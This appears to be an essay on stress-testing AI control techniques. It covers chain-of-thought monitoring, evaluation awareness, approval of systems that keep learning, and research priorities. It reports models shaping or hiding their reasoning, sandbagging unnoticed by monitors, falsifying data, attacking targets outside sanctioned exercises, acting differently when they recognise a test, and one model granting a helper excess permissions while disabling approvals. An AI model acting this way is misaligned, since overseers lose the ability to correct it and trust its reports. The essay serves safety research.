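The first C programmers could have written that one-sentence warning themselves. Their programs took for granted that incoming text would fit into the space reserved for it, and they only had to ask what might make this false. A laboratory can question its own control techniques in the same way, without waiting for a critic:

1. List what the technique assumes about the AI system and its overseers.
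2. Negate each assumption.
3. Describe a capability or design change that would make the negation true.
4. Look for a trend towards it in existing systems.
5. Choose a measurement, and a level at which to stop relying on the technique.
6. Estimate what a repair would cost.

In the C example, the negation is that some text will be too long. This becomes likely once programs accept text from strangers over a network, and in the 1970s more and more computers were joining networks. A company could have counted its programs that accepted outside text and refused to run any that didn't check the length. Adding the check takes a line or two while someone is writing the program, but far more work after others have built on it for twenty years.

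The fifth step is easy to skip. A laboratory that hasn't chosen a level in advance will compare each new model with the last, and each decline may look too small to justify delaying a finished product. The level also has to leave time for a repair, such as the year it took to build the AI reviewer in the earlier case.

The procedure can't find a development that breaks an assumption nobody has listed. But each result gives the laboratory something to measure, which a general warning about future AI does not.

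### Reading a model's written reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitoring assumes that the reasoning that matters passes through text that overseers can understand. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why this is often true. On hard tasks, a model can't succeed without writing down intermediate steps. On easier tasks, it tends to write them down anyway. The first reason is a much safer basis for monitoring, because the next round of training could remove the tendency.

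A transformer has to write out long chains of reasoning because of its design. Information moves up through the layers while the network computes a token, and it can get back to the lower layers only through a token the model has written. If each layer counts as one step, a 60-layer network can do about 60 steps in a row before the result has to pass through the text. By writing 1,000 tokens, it can do up to 60,000 steps in a row, but overseers can then inspect the reasoning at 1,000 points.

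Negating the assumptions gives at least four kinds of breaking development, all of which Korbak and colleagues discuss.

| Assumption | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| Hard tasks need written steps | Models can do long reasoning internally |
| The steps are in language people understand | Training that rewards only correct answers lets the text drift away from readable English |
| The text reflects the real reasoning | Training rewards text that looks good, or models learn to shape it deliberately |
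| Serious harm takes a lot of reasoning | People trust models with tasks where one simple action can do great damage |

The clearest design change is reasoning in internal vectors, which are long lists of numbers. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) describes models that feed the vector from their last layer back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word. These vectors need not correspond to words. In the 60-layer example, feeding vectors back 1,000 times would allow 60,000 steps of reasoning in a row without producing any text for overseers to read.

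Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI has used a milder design in part of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In a looped transformer, information goes through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything. If a 20-layer block in the 60-layer network runs ten times, the network can do 240 steps in a row without writing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Several of the safety experts who criticized the design were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might go further. Pachocki and one of these critics, Daniel Kokotajlo, were co-authors of the 2025 paper, which suggests that developers consider whether to go ahead with a design that lacks readable reasoning and document their decision.

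Even without a change in the model's design, training can make its chain of thought a worse guide to how it reached its answer. This may happen if developers reward the chain of thought for being short or inoffensive. Training the answers to please raters may also change the reasoning, because the same network writes both. Monitoring can contribute too. If a laboratory reads the reasoning to find models that cheat, then removes the opportunities for cheating that it discovers, cheating that never appears in the text survives. After many training runs, it may be the only kind left.

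Researchers can check for a trend in model design before anyone trains the model. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) provides an algorithm that calculates an upper limit on how many consecutive steps a network can perform without passing through anything people can interpret. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), from the nonprofit Redwood Research, applies a related measure to models whose weights are public. That measure has grown slowly in recent years, mostly with the number of layers, but reasoning in internal vectors could increase it greatly.

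A new design doesn't necessarily make AI harder to control. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that refines a whole stretch of text in several passes instead of writing one token at a time. It concludes that most of the benefits of a readable chain of thought remain, though later designs might lose them.

Ordinary training doesn't change these calculations, so they can't detect a model that makes better use of the same layers, or one that has learned to control what it writes. In March 2026 OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of the second ability, in which a model is told to follow an instruction about its reasoning text, such as to write only in lowercase. None of the 13 models managed this more than 15.4% of the time, and more reinforcement learning seemed to make them worse at it. One small model's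 score fell by more than a factor of ten during training. OpenAI called the test a canary, an early warning in case models became better at shaping their reasoning.

The warning came six months later, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model. In one test, AISI had the model solve mathematics problems without writing any reasoning, and measured how long the problems it failed half the time would take a person.

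| Measurement | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over its reasoning text, OpenAI (750–1,250 tokens) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Control over its reasoning text, AISI | not reported | 48% | 93% |
| Mathematics without written reasoning, AISI | not reported | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's monitorability, meaning how well overseers can detect misbehaviour by watching it, is lower than its predecessor's. Astra's reasoning reveals less mainly because it is shorter and often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. The difference mostly disappears when the reasoning is longer, but in some tests Astra gave a plausible reason for an answer that something else had influenced.

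OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes didn't cause the increase in control. If so, the design change that alarmed the critics didn't weaken this part of the technique, although OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion and is still looking for the cause. Control also rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI had seen it fall during training in March. A laboratory that extended the March trend would have expected more training to help.

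The assumption still partly holds. OpenAI gave Astra hidden mathematics tasks that were too hard for it to solve without written reasoning, and a monitor that could see everything always noticed that it was working on them. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside ordinary text about something else. So the need for written reasoning still protects overseers, but Astra needs it for fewer tasks than the previous model did.

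This suggests when a laboratory should stop assuming that a model needs its chain of thought to cause a catastrophe. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for evidence of that need. Suppose a laboratory estimates that the simplest catastrophic plan would take a skilled person four hours to think through. Astra's limit without a chain of thought is about half an hour. If the next model improves by the same factor as Astra did, 8.6, its limit will be about 4.4 hours, so the laboratory should drop the assumption before it builds that model. It might need to do so sooner, because these limits describe tasks that a model completes half the time, and even a 5% chance of success could be too dangerous. On the other hand, AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would make its result too high. Competition mathematics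 may also be a poor guide to a model's ability to carry out sabotage.

Easier measurements can supplement this one. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to rate the reasoning for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer). A model could score well on both by writing a clear and complete argument that played no part in its decision, so a low score is more informative than a high one. OpenAI says it won't accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that good behaviour generalises, but it gives no number for that limit.

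How hard a technique is to repair depends on which assumption fails. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) argues that training after pretraining can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor, which would be an easy repair if it worked on a frontier model. OpenAI is looking for training that does this without teaching models to hide their reasoning. Monitors can also check a model's actions, and in one of OpenAI's sabotage tests, a specialised monitor with access to both the reasoning and the actions missed almost nothing. But monitors were poor at recognising when Astra had followed an instruction to do badly on purpose, since deliberate failure looks much like an honest mistake.

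Refusing a new design could put a developer at a far greater disadvantage. Kahn mentions studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. If those savings carried over to the largest models, a developer that refused the design would need two to ten times as much computing power for the same performance. By Christiano's measures that is a very large disadvantage, which is why Kokotajlo wants a standard for the whole industry.

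### Testing behaviour

A laboratory that tests a model before relying on it assumes that the model acts the same way in tests and in use. The barrel example showed how this assumption can fail when tests leave out an important option. It can also fail when tests include the option, if the model can tell it is being tested.

This can matter even if the model has no secret plan. It may have learned that graders punish shortcuts, so it may take shortcuts only when nobody seems to be grading. It may also behave worse in tests because it treats what it does there as unreal.

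Evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model thinks it is being tested, seems to be rising. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that it had risen during training. For Astra's system card, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with simulated tools. Astra showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. In Apollo's tests, the rate was 41.1% for Astra and 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Astra's rate reached 50.6% when it reasoned for as long as possible. These tests differ too much to plot on one curve, but in each comparison the later model or the later stage of training had the higher rate.

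How much this matters depends on *which* tests the model recognises. Suppose it never misbehaves in a test that it recognises, and that it recognises a fraction r of them at random. If a laboratory measures a rate of misbehaviour m, the rate in unrecognised situations is

m/(1 − r).

If r is 9.6%, the true rate is only 11% higher than the measured one. If r is 50.6%, it is about twice as high, and it doesn't reach ten times the measured rate until r is 90%. But recognition may not be random. If 96 tests in 1,000 offer a chance to do serious harm, and the model recognises exactly those, a recognition rate of 9.6% makes the results worthless.

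In the replayed tasks, OpenAI found 53% fewer serious violations by Astra than by GPT-5.6 Sol. When it left out the tasks where either model showed awareness, the figure was about 57%. So the awareness OpenAI detected doesn't explain the improvement. But OpenAI measures awareness by reading the chain of thought, and awareness that a model doesn't express there could still explain it.

In a simulated research task run by Apollo, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo says that low rates of misbehaviour aren't substantial evidence about whether Astra is aligned, because of the high awareness and because its testing lasted only three days.

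AISI found a case where recognising a simulation might make a model look worse. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that the exercise might be a simulation. If it attacks only when the exercise really is one, the results exaggerate the danger. But in earlier incidents, other developers' models exceeded their instructions after wrongly saying that parts of their environment were simulated. A model that treats simulations as harmless could therefore be dangerous if it mistakes real environments for simulations.

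A laboratory might decide to stop counting good results as evidence once a model behaves measurably better in tests it recognises. That difference is hard to measure when violations are rare. Astra's 54,218 tasks produced only 34 of the more serious flags. If Astra recognised 9.6% of the tasks and recognition made no difference, we would expect about three of the flags to come from those tasks. Even if none did, the difference would be barely statistically significant. A laboratory could run more tasks to get more data, or set a limit on the recognition rate, as Apollo in effect did when it declined to draw conclusions.

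The main fix is to make tests more realistic, and replaying real work is a good way to do that. OpenAI checked its simulation by asking GPT-5.6 Sol to pick out the real record from a pair. Sol chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. But replaying requires records of real work. A laboratory has plenty of these for routine coding and none for jobs that no model has done before, which are often the ones it most wants to test. Making tests of those jobs realistic may take new ideas.

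### Approving a system before release

Laboratories also examine systems before approving them for use. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, followed by a period of restricted use. This kind of approval assumes that the approved system is the one that later runs.

This is roughly true today because a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) usually stay the same between releases. It would stop being true if the system kept changing after approval. Learning during use would cause this, because a model's daily work would continue to adjust its weights. So would long-term memory, where the weights stay fixed but the model keeps notes and consults them later. Notes in ordinary language are easier to control, since people can read them and delete the bad ones, while nobody can read a change to billions of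 weights that way.

The best evidence that small changes can matter comes from experiments on training, not from systems that learn on the job. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) describes work by Betley and colleagues, who trained language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code. The models then behaved badly in many areas unrelated to code. A system that had passed every test before such training could fail many of them afterwards. However, the researchers chose the training data, so we can't infer from the experiment how often ordinary work would have a similar effect.

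Fixed weights don't guarantee fixed behaviour either. Dung and Mai also cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which a model misbehaved only when its input contained a particular phrase, and standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. The researchers deliberately trained the model to behave this way, but the experiment shows that a model can pass tests and then act quite differently because of a few words. With long-term memory, every input could include words from months of earlier work.

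Products are already moving in this direction. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September 2026 and added an appendix on 29 September about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Within four weeks, people could use the model in a form that the original card didn't describe. An agent can also change the conditions of its own approval. When a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper in one of the replayed tasks, Astra gave the helper more permissions than the job required and turned off approval for individual actions.

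To measure drift, a laboratory could repeat its release tests on copies that have been in use for a while, with their memories intact. If 300 randomly chosen copies all pass, the laboratory can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all copies would fail. It should decide before release what share of failing copies is acceptable, and withdraw the approval if a larger share of the sample fails.

Suppose 100,000 copies of an AI system each learn separately, and each day's learning has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a copy fail. After a year, about 3.6% of them, or 3,600 copies, would fail. A sample of 300 would include about 11 of these, so the laboratory would easily notice the problem, but finding the rest would mean testing every copy. If all copies share what they learn, there is only one system to test, but a single bad change reaches all 100,000.

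The simplest fix is to return every copy to its approved state once a month. With the same daily risk, at most about 0.3% of the copies would fail at any time. But each reset would erase a month of learning, and users would have bought the system partly because it learns. A competitor that never reset its copies would offer a more useful product, and the control gap would widen.

Testing each new version is better if the tests can finish before the next version arrives. Apollo had three days to test Astra and considered that short. If a system changed every day and testing took three days, each result would describe a version that was already out of date. The laboratory could save up the changes and approve them together once a week, which is an easy fix if users can tolerate the delay. There is no obvious fix for a system that has to learn within hours to be useful, and the laboratory would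 probably have to monitor it in use instead of approving it in advance.

### When one development breaks several techniques

A laboratory with several techniques can survive the loss of one, unless the same development breaks the others too. Engineers call the use of several independent protections "defence in depth". Dung and Mai examine how independent the protections for AI really are. They compare seven alignment techniques:

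- RLHF.
- Feedback from an AI that applies written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels and, ideally, ends up better than the supervisor.
- Debate.
- Representation engineering, which finds patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them.
- Iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI assistants, and a new model learns from the combined results.
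- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.

They then ask which of seven conditions could make each technique fail. The last column of the table below lists cases they call unclear and a few where their discussion doesn't match their summary chart.

| Condition | Techniques that could fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can't or won't pay the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
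| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models become strongly deceptive early in training | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | Iterated amplification |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
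| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Training in good behaviour generalises dangerously | All except Scientist AI | |

The three techniques that are easiest to add to present systems share almost all their failure conditions. AI feedback is vulnerable to all five conditions that threaten RLHF, and to collusion as well. Adding it may reduce a laboratory's everyday mistakes, but it won't improve protection against any of those five conditions. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure condition, dangerous generalisation, so Dung and Mai recommend more work on combining them. Nobody has yet shown that they work well together in a frontier model.

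The number of shared conditions is a poor measure of risk, because one condition may be much more likely than the others. The entries are also theoretical judgements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. But even one shared condition limits how much protection extra techniques can add. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a development that breaks every technique, and that otherwise each technique independently has a 10% chance of failing. With n techniques, the chance that all of them fail is

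0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1ⁿ.

That is 10.9% for one technique, 2.0% for two, 1.1% for three and 1.0% for ten. After the third, the laboratory would gain far more by finding a technique that survives the shared development than by adding another that doesn't.

Dung and Mai leave out monitoring and safety tests, but monitoring, testing and approval also depend on each other. Approval relies on test results, and laboratories read the chain of thought to find out whether a model recognised the tests. If models did most of their reasoning in internal vectors, overseers could not read that reasoning as text, so they would find the tests harder to interpret and have less reason to trust an approval based on them. Long-term memory could also weaken both testing and approval, since a model that remembers months of real work may more easily notice when a test looks different.

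The release of Astra shows how this can affect a real decision. OpenAI accepted lower monitorability partly because its alignment tests showed better behaviour than before. Those tests are less convincing if Astra recognises them, and OpenAI judges how often Astra does partly from its reasoning text, which has become less informative. OpenAI says readers should consider evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring when they interpret the test results. It also has evidence that doesn't come from Astra's text, including the comparison between real and simulated records. But in that comparison GPT-5.6 Sol had to spot the simulation, and Astra might notice differences that Sol misses.

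## Choosing research without knowing the future techniques

A laboratory can search for breaking developments only among those that somebody can describe. Critics who warn about developments that nobody can describe often advise the laboratory to stop working on present control techniques, or to turn to questions that don't depend on any technique. This may be bad advice even if the warning is right, because the laboratory also needs a reason to think the other research would do better.

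Work can also be useful before it goes out of date. In the 1890s New York had more than 100,000 horses, and their manure threatened public health. Cars later removed the problem, so an engineer who spent a career on street cleaning would have left little that we use today. But the streets would have been cleaner in the meantime, and nobody in 1890 could have designed an airbag instead. The comparison is less reassuring for AI if nearly all the danger comes from later systems.

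### Reasons on each side

Christiano argues, in a case that Arbital reproduces, for working mainly on foreseeable techniques because researchers can think about concrete designs and run experiments on them. He adds that researchers influence events most if AI arrives soon, since otherwise a larger and better-informed field will probably redo their work. Foreseeable systems can also serve as a rough model of later ones. Finally, the work connects control researchers with the people who build AI and will eventually have to put control into practical designs.

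He also gives three reasons to favor foundational work. Work on present techniques may become irrelevant when techniques change. Few people work on foundational questions, so one more person might add more there. And some theoretical progress may have to happen in sequence, which would make an early start valuable.

Neglect is a better argument for foundational work now than it was when Christiano responded to it. He pointed out that hardly any practical AI research was aimed at control either, and he thought that someone interested in scalable methods would find at most a handful of full-time researchers on the most promising problems. That is no longer true. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their safety team at Google DeepMind has advised more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years, besides doing its own.

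*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the argument some support. It claims that current progress favours operational rigor, while alignment depends more on conceptual and epistemic rigor (roughly, clear ideas and well-founded claims). But a field's neglect is a reason to enter it only if more work there would help, and researchers on foundational questions often cannot test by experiment whether they are making progress.

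### Progress that has to happen in sequence

The case for starting on theory early is strongest if the theory needs many steps, each of which takes a year and builds on the one before. Ten thousand researchers would then get through the steps no faster than ten, so a year's delay now would delay the finished theory by a year, however large the field later became.

Christiano replies that even if progress is strictly sequential, the later field loses only the advantage of its larger size. It still has more years to work in, as well as better tools and information. At one step a year, an extra year of work increases the number of completed steps by 10% if AI arrives in 10 years, but by only 2.5% if it arrives in 40.

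Whether the larger percentage matters more depends on how many steps the theory needs. If it needs 41, the extra year completes the theory in the long scenario but still leaves the field 30 steps away in the short one. Christiano recognised this exception, saying that some people think the chain of necessary developments is so long that safety work for the short term is a lost cause, but he was highly sceptical. If nobody knows how many steps the theory needs, and 11 is at least as likely as 41, the extra year is at least as likely to complete the theory in the short scenario as in the long one.

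AI systems that do research could also reduce the value of starting research early. If they complete each step ten times as fast as people do, a year of human work today saves them about five weeks. That assumes people can trust their results, which is doubtful for theory that is hard to check.

### What it is worth to know the design

Another possibility is to wait until people know what powerful AI will look like. In 2016 Christiano gave a limit on how much that knowledge could speed up the work. Take the critic's worst case, in which each possible design needs a completely different control technique and work on the wrong one is useless. A laboratory that knows the design puts all its effort, W, into the right technique. A laboratory that doesn't know can put all its effort into the likeliest design, which has probability p. Its expected useful work is then pW, so knowing the design multiplies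 useful work by

W/(pW) = 1/p.

The second laboratory might have a better plan than putting all its effort into one design. That would narrow the difference, so 1/p is an upper limit. With four equally likely designs, p is 25% and the knowledge makes a laboratory at most four times as productive. If one design has a 70% probability, the limit is about 1.4 times.

The limit falls if some work carries over between designs. If half of the work on one design is useful for another, the expected useful work is p + (1 − p)/2 of the total. Knowing the design then multiplies useful work by 1.6 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. Christiano expected the most important details to be large architectural choices, and he thought there were relatively few of those.

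One of the bound's assumptions is that someone can describe the most likely design well enough to work on it. If there is a 60% chance that powerful AI will use a technique nobody can describe, and the most likely design that can be described has a 10% chance, then p is 10% and the limit is ten. This is the situation the critic has in mind, and the bound gives little reassurance in it.

Betting on the most likely design also makes sense only if safety work would be about equally valuable whichever design is adopted. If the most likely design would be safe without any such work, betting on it achieves nothing.

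The bound also assumes a fixed amount of effort before AI arrives. It can fail if the laboratory has to finish the right technique however long that takes. Suppose each technique takes a year, one design has a 70% probability, and three others have 10% each. Working through them from most to least likely takes 1.6 years on average, above the limit of 1.4. If 300 designs instead share the remaining 30% equally, the average is about 46 years. A real laboratory would stop guessing once somebody built the system, but by then it might need the technique immediately.

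Finally, 1/p measures only the benefit of knowing which design to work on. People who have the system can also experiment on it. Christiano thought this might make them several times as efficient, but claimed it wouldn't take them from having no idea how to proceed to knowing what to do.

### How much more early work counts

A laboratory that waits may therefore become several times as productive, but its work may also matter less by then. Christiano guessed in 2016 that an hour of work on alignment was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived by 2031 as if it arrived later. He based this on diminishing returns, since a field that works for longer will already have done the most useful things.

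Let q be the probability that AI arrives soon, and suppose that work for one scenario is useless in the other. If work counts L times as much in the early scenario, it is the better choice when

Lq > 1 − q.

With L = 10, this holds for any q above 1/11, or about 9%. With L = 2, q has to be above 33%, or above 67% if early work counts half as much. Someone who thinks AI will probably come late can still have good reason to prepare for it coming soon, but how strong that reason is depends heavily on a number that Christiano called a guess.

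Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes the usual case for a high L. It argues that this case omits major considerations in favour of longer timelines and that people have neglected the expected value of the future in each scenario. Forethought calls the note rough and published it for feedback, so it is better evidence that L is uncertain than that L is low.

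The assumption that work can't be used in both scenarios is also too strong. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* expects work for short timelines to transfer fairly well to long ones, and work for long timelines to transfer less well to short ones. If so, the laboratory can prepare for early AI and still use some of that work if AI is late. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to pin down the date, and that this uncertainty matters even more for the field's whole portfolio than for any one person's choice. One researcher can specialise in an unlikely scenario as long as others cover the rest.

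Long-term work also doesn't have to be abstract theory. A 2014 analysis for the Global Priorities Project recommended more early work on setting direction, improving researchers' abilities and growing the field. A researcher who has learned to design a careful test can use that skill on a new kind of AI, even if they have to rewrite every test.

### Principles meant to carry over

In his dispute with Greenblatt, John Wentworth expected a change of paradigm. He looks for principles in today's framework that are simple and general enough to survive a new one, and doesn't advise people to guess what comes next. His example is Emmy Noether's 1918 theorem that every symmetry in the laws of physics implies a conserved quantity. For instance, energy is conserved because the laws stay the same over time. The principle carried over to quantum mechanics even though her proof, which covered classical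 physics, didn't.

He has considered jumping straight to the next framework. But a few known failures of the present one leave too many possible replacements, and researchers need established principles to narrow the search. He proposes his Telephone Theorem as one such principle: over a long enough distance, information is either completely lost or almost perfectly preserved. He expects some version of this to hold even if the definitions of "information" and "distance" change.

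As a warning, Wentworth points to Chris Olah's team, which had studied the internals of image networks and then, in his view, started almost from scratch on transformers. A commenter disagreed, saying that the team had made quick progress on transformers and that the idea of circuits (small groups of connected parts that perform a recognisable function) seemed to have carried over well. Wentworth's minimum advice to Olah was to look for tools that work on both image and text models. A laboratory can do something similar today by trying a control technique on an ordinary transformer and on a model that refines a whole stretch of text in several passes. Success on both doesn't guarantee success on a third kind of system, but a failure on either takes little effort to discover.

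Noether's principle had an advantage that a principle about AI may lack. Quantum mechanics had to agree with classical mechanics about everyday objects, because classical mechanics was already accurate there, whereas a new AI technique doesn't have to reproduce anything about transformers. But the new technique will have to work in the same world, so principles about the world and the tasks in it seem more likely to last than principles about networks. Shah and Farquhar mention a result of this kind, a proof that generally competent agents must learn a model of their world and that people can identify this model from the agents' behaviour. The result doesn't depend on the agents being transformers, but it doesn't explain how to make them behave well.

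*Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) also makes a case for longer-lasting research. Barnett and Gillen wrote from MIRI, but the paper gives their own views, not the institute's. (This is Peter Barnett, not the Barnett who wrote about GPT-4 and human values.) They want research that is still valid for extremely powerful systems, or foundational research that avoids the problems of behavioural training, which adjusts an AI based on its outward behaviour.

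Barnett and Gillen consider an AI that does novel science on the scale of curing cancer. Nobody can specify the steps in advance, so the AI has to pursue an outcome through unforeseen obstacles, and Barnett and Gillen expect it to act as if it had goals. It also has to learn new facts and skills, which can change how it behaves. Behavioural training leaves many possible goals open, so they conclude that the AI will probably pursue one that people don't want.

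This does describe a capability state, but the technique that fails in it is one developers already use. Barnett and Gillen assume that developers will keep using behavioural training, and they decline to speculate about the advances that might replace it. Their case for foundational research therefore depends on present methods still being in use when AI becomes dangerous, whereas the critic's case depends on those methods having been replaced by then.

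### Whether abstract work assumes just as much

Christiano replies to advocates of abstract research that they also make assumptions about future AI. Two examples support him. MIRI's tiling work assumed agents that act on proofs. Wentworth builds on probability, information theory and causal models, and says this framework leaves out mathematical abstractions such as linearity. Christiano adds that most of the researchers he knew who objected to MIRI's agenda found its long-term vision implausible. There were no agreed rules for settling that disagreement, and even spectacular success on the agenda wouldn't have removed their objection.

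One research programme's assumptions can be more doubtful than another's. A theorem about every competent agent assumes strictly less than the same theorem about competent transformers. But very general results usually help less with any particular system. Suppose a tool for transformers has a 50% chance of applying to the first dangerous AI and would remove 10% of the risk if it did, while a general result has a 90% chance of applying and would remove 2%. In expectation, the tool removes 5% of the risk and the general result removes 1.8%. The general result would be the better choice only if the tool's chance of applying were below 18%.

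These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the comparison a laboratory has to make. Christiano's reply is a good answer to the claim that abstract work is immune to changes in technique, but it doesn't show that abstract work is as exposed to them as less abstract work is.

### Stating the assumptions and reviewing them

Every research plan makes assumptions. A laboratory can write them down, plan as if they are true, and change the plan if one turns out to be false. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) does this for Google DeepMind.

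| Assumption | What it leads them to do |
|---|---|
| The current paradigm continues for the foreseeable future | Develop oversight for systems that learn and search |
| AI abilities don't stop at the human level | Use AI to help oversee AI |
| The timing is very uncertain, but powerful AI by 2030 is plausible | Prefer protections that they can quickly add to present systems |
| Automated research may greatly speed up progress | Let AI take on more of the safety work |
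| Ability doesn't jump suddenly | Test repeatedly, and leave the most powerful systems for later |

*On Google's Safety Plan*, an outside commentary, welcomes the explicit assumptions, which make the plan easier to criticise. The first is that the current paradigm will continue. Shah and colleagues define this paradigm as increasing computation and data, learning and search, and more efficient algorithms. Their examples of something outside it are systems that hardly learn at all and digital copies of human minds. LeCun's world models and Byrnes's brain-like AGI would both learn, so they would probably fall within it. This makes the assumption fairly safe, but checking whether it holds is a poor way to detect that safety techniques are failing, because RLHF or the reading of written reasoning could stop working while it still held.

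Shah and colleagues say that if progress stalls, much of their research would lose its relevance, but much of the danger would also go away. If a different paradigm replaces the current one, they say, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to reconsider the whole approach.

For each risk, they either start research now or defer it until there is more evidence about the abilities behind the risk. One risk they defer is goal drift, in which a system learns so much while in use that its goals change and its safety training no longer holds. They gave three reasons to think goal drift was not close. In an earlier forecast, AI lagged far behind people at learning how to learn. The ARC-AGI benchmark, a set of puzzles that are easy for people and were meant to be hard for AI, tests the same skill. Architectures at the time could also do only limited reasoning in sequence.

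The second reason has since weakened. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the model scored 97.5% on the first version. The looped design in GPT-6 Astra also allows somewhat more reasoning in sequence, which is relevant to the third reason. Neither development shows that goal drift is near, and a high score on one set of puzzles may reflect a narrower skill than the benchmark's designers intended to measure. But a laboratory that defers a risk for stated reasons should reconsider it when those reasons weaken. Shah and Farquhar's July 2026 summary doesn't mention goal drift, and it still calls the 2025 paper the best account of the team's overall vision.

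The summary does describe other changes of plan. The team used to favour conceptual work that it thought could scale to superintelligence, and it avoided the immediate priorities for Google's Gemini models because those priorities seemed poor analogies for future risks. It now also works on aligning Gemini itself. Shah and Farquhar think progress on current models can transfer directly to the systems that will substantially accelerate AI research, because the two are probably similar enough. They add that present choices may shape later models, and that near-future Gemini models might themselves drive AI research.

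They also prepare for the possibility that a model's reasoning stops being readable. In that case, they expect to rely next on AI control, in the narrow sense of restraining a model that may be misaligned. Some of the team's work on model internals is also meant to prepare for that case. A plan for the failure of a specific assumption is much easier to act on than a general promise to reconsider everything after a change of paradigm.

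At least one change of direction came from experiments on existing models rather than from a new kind of AI. The team's work on model internals had focused on sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a network's activity into a few active components. The team moved most of that effort elsewhere after it tried the method on practical tasks and got mainly negative results, which showed that the method was less useful than the team had hoped.

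To align superintelligence, Shah and colleagues rely on a handover like the one Greenblatt had in mind, in which earlier aligned systems help align later ones. They say monitoring alone wouldn't be enough for the handover, because it aims only to prevent severe harm. Barnett and Gillen reject this plan. They count alignment research among the hard tasks that require a dangerous level of ability, so they think present techniques would already have failed on the first system able to do that research.
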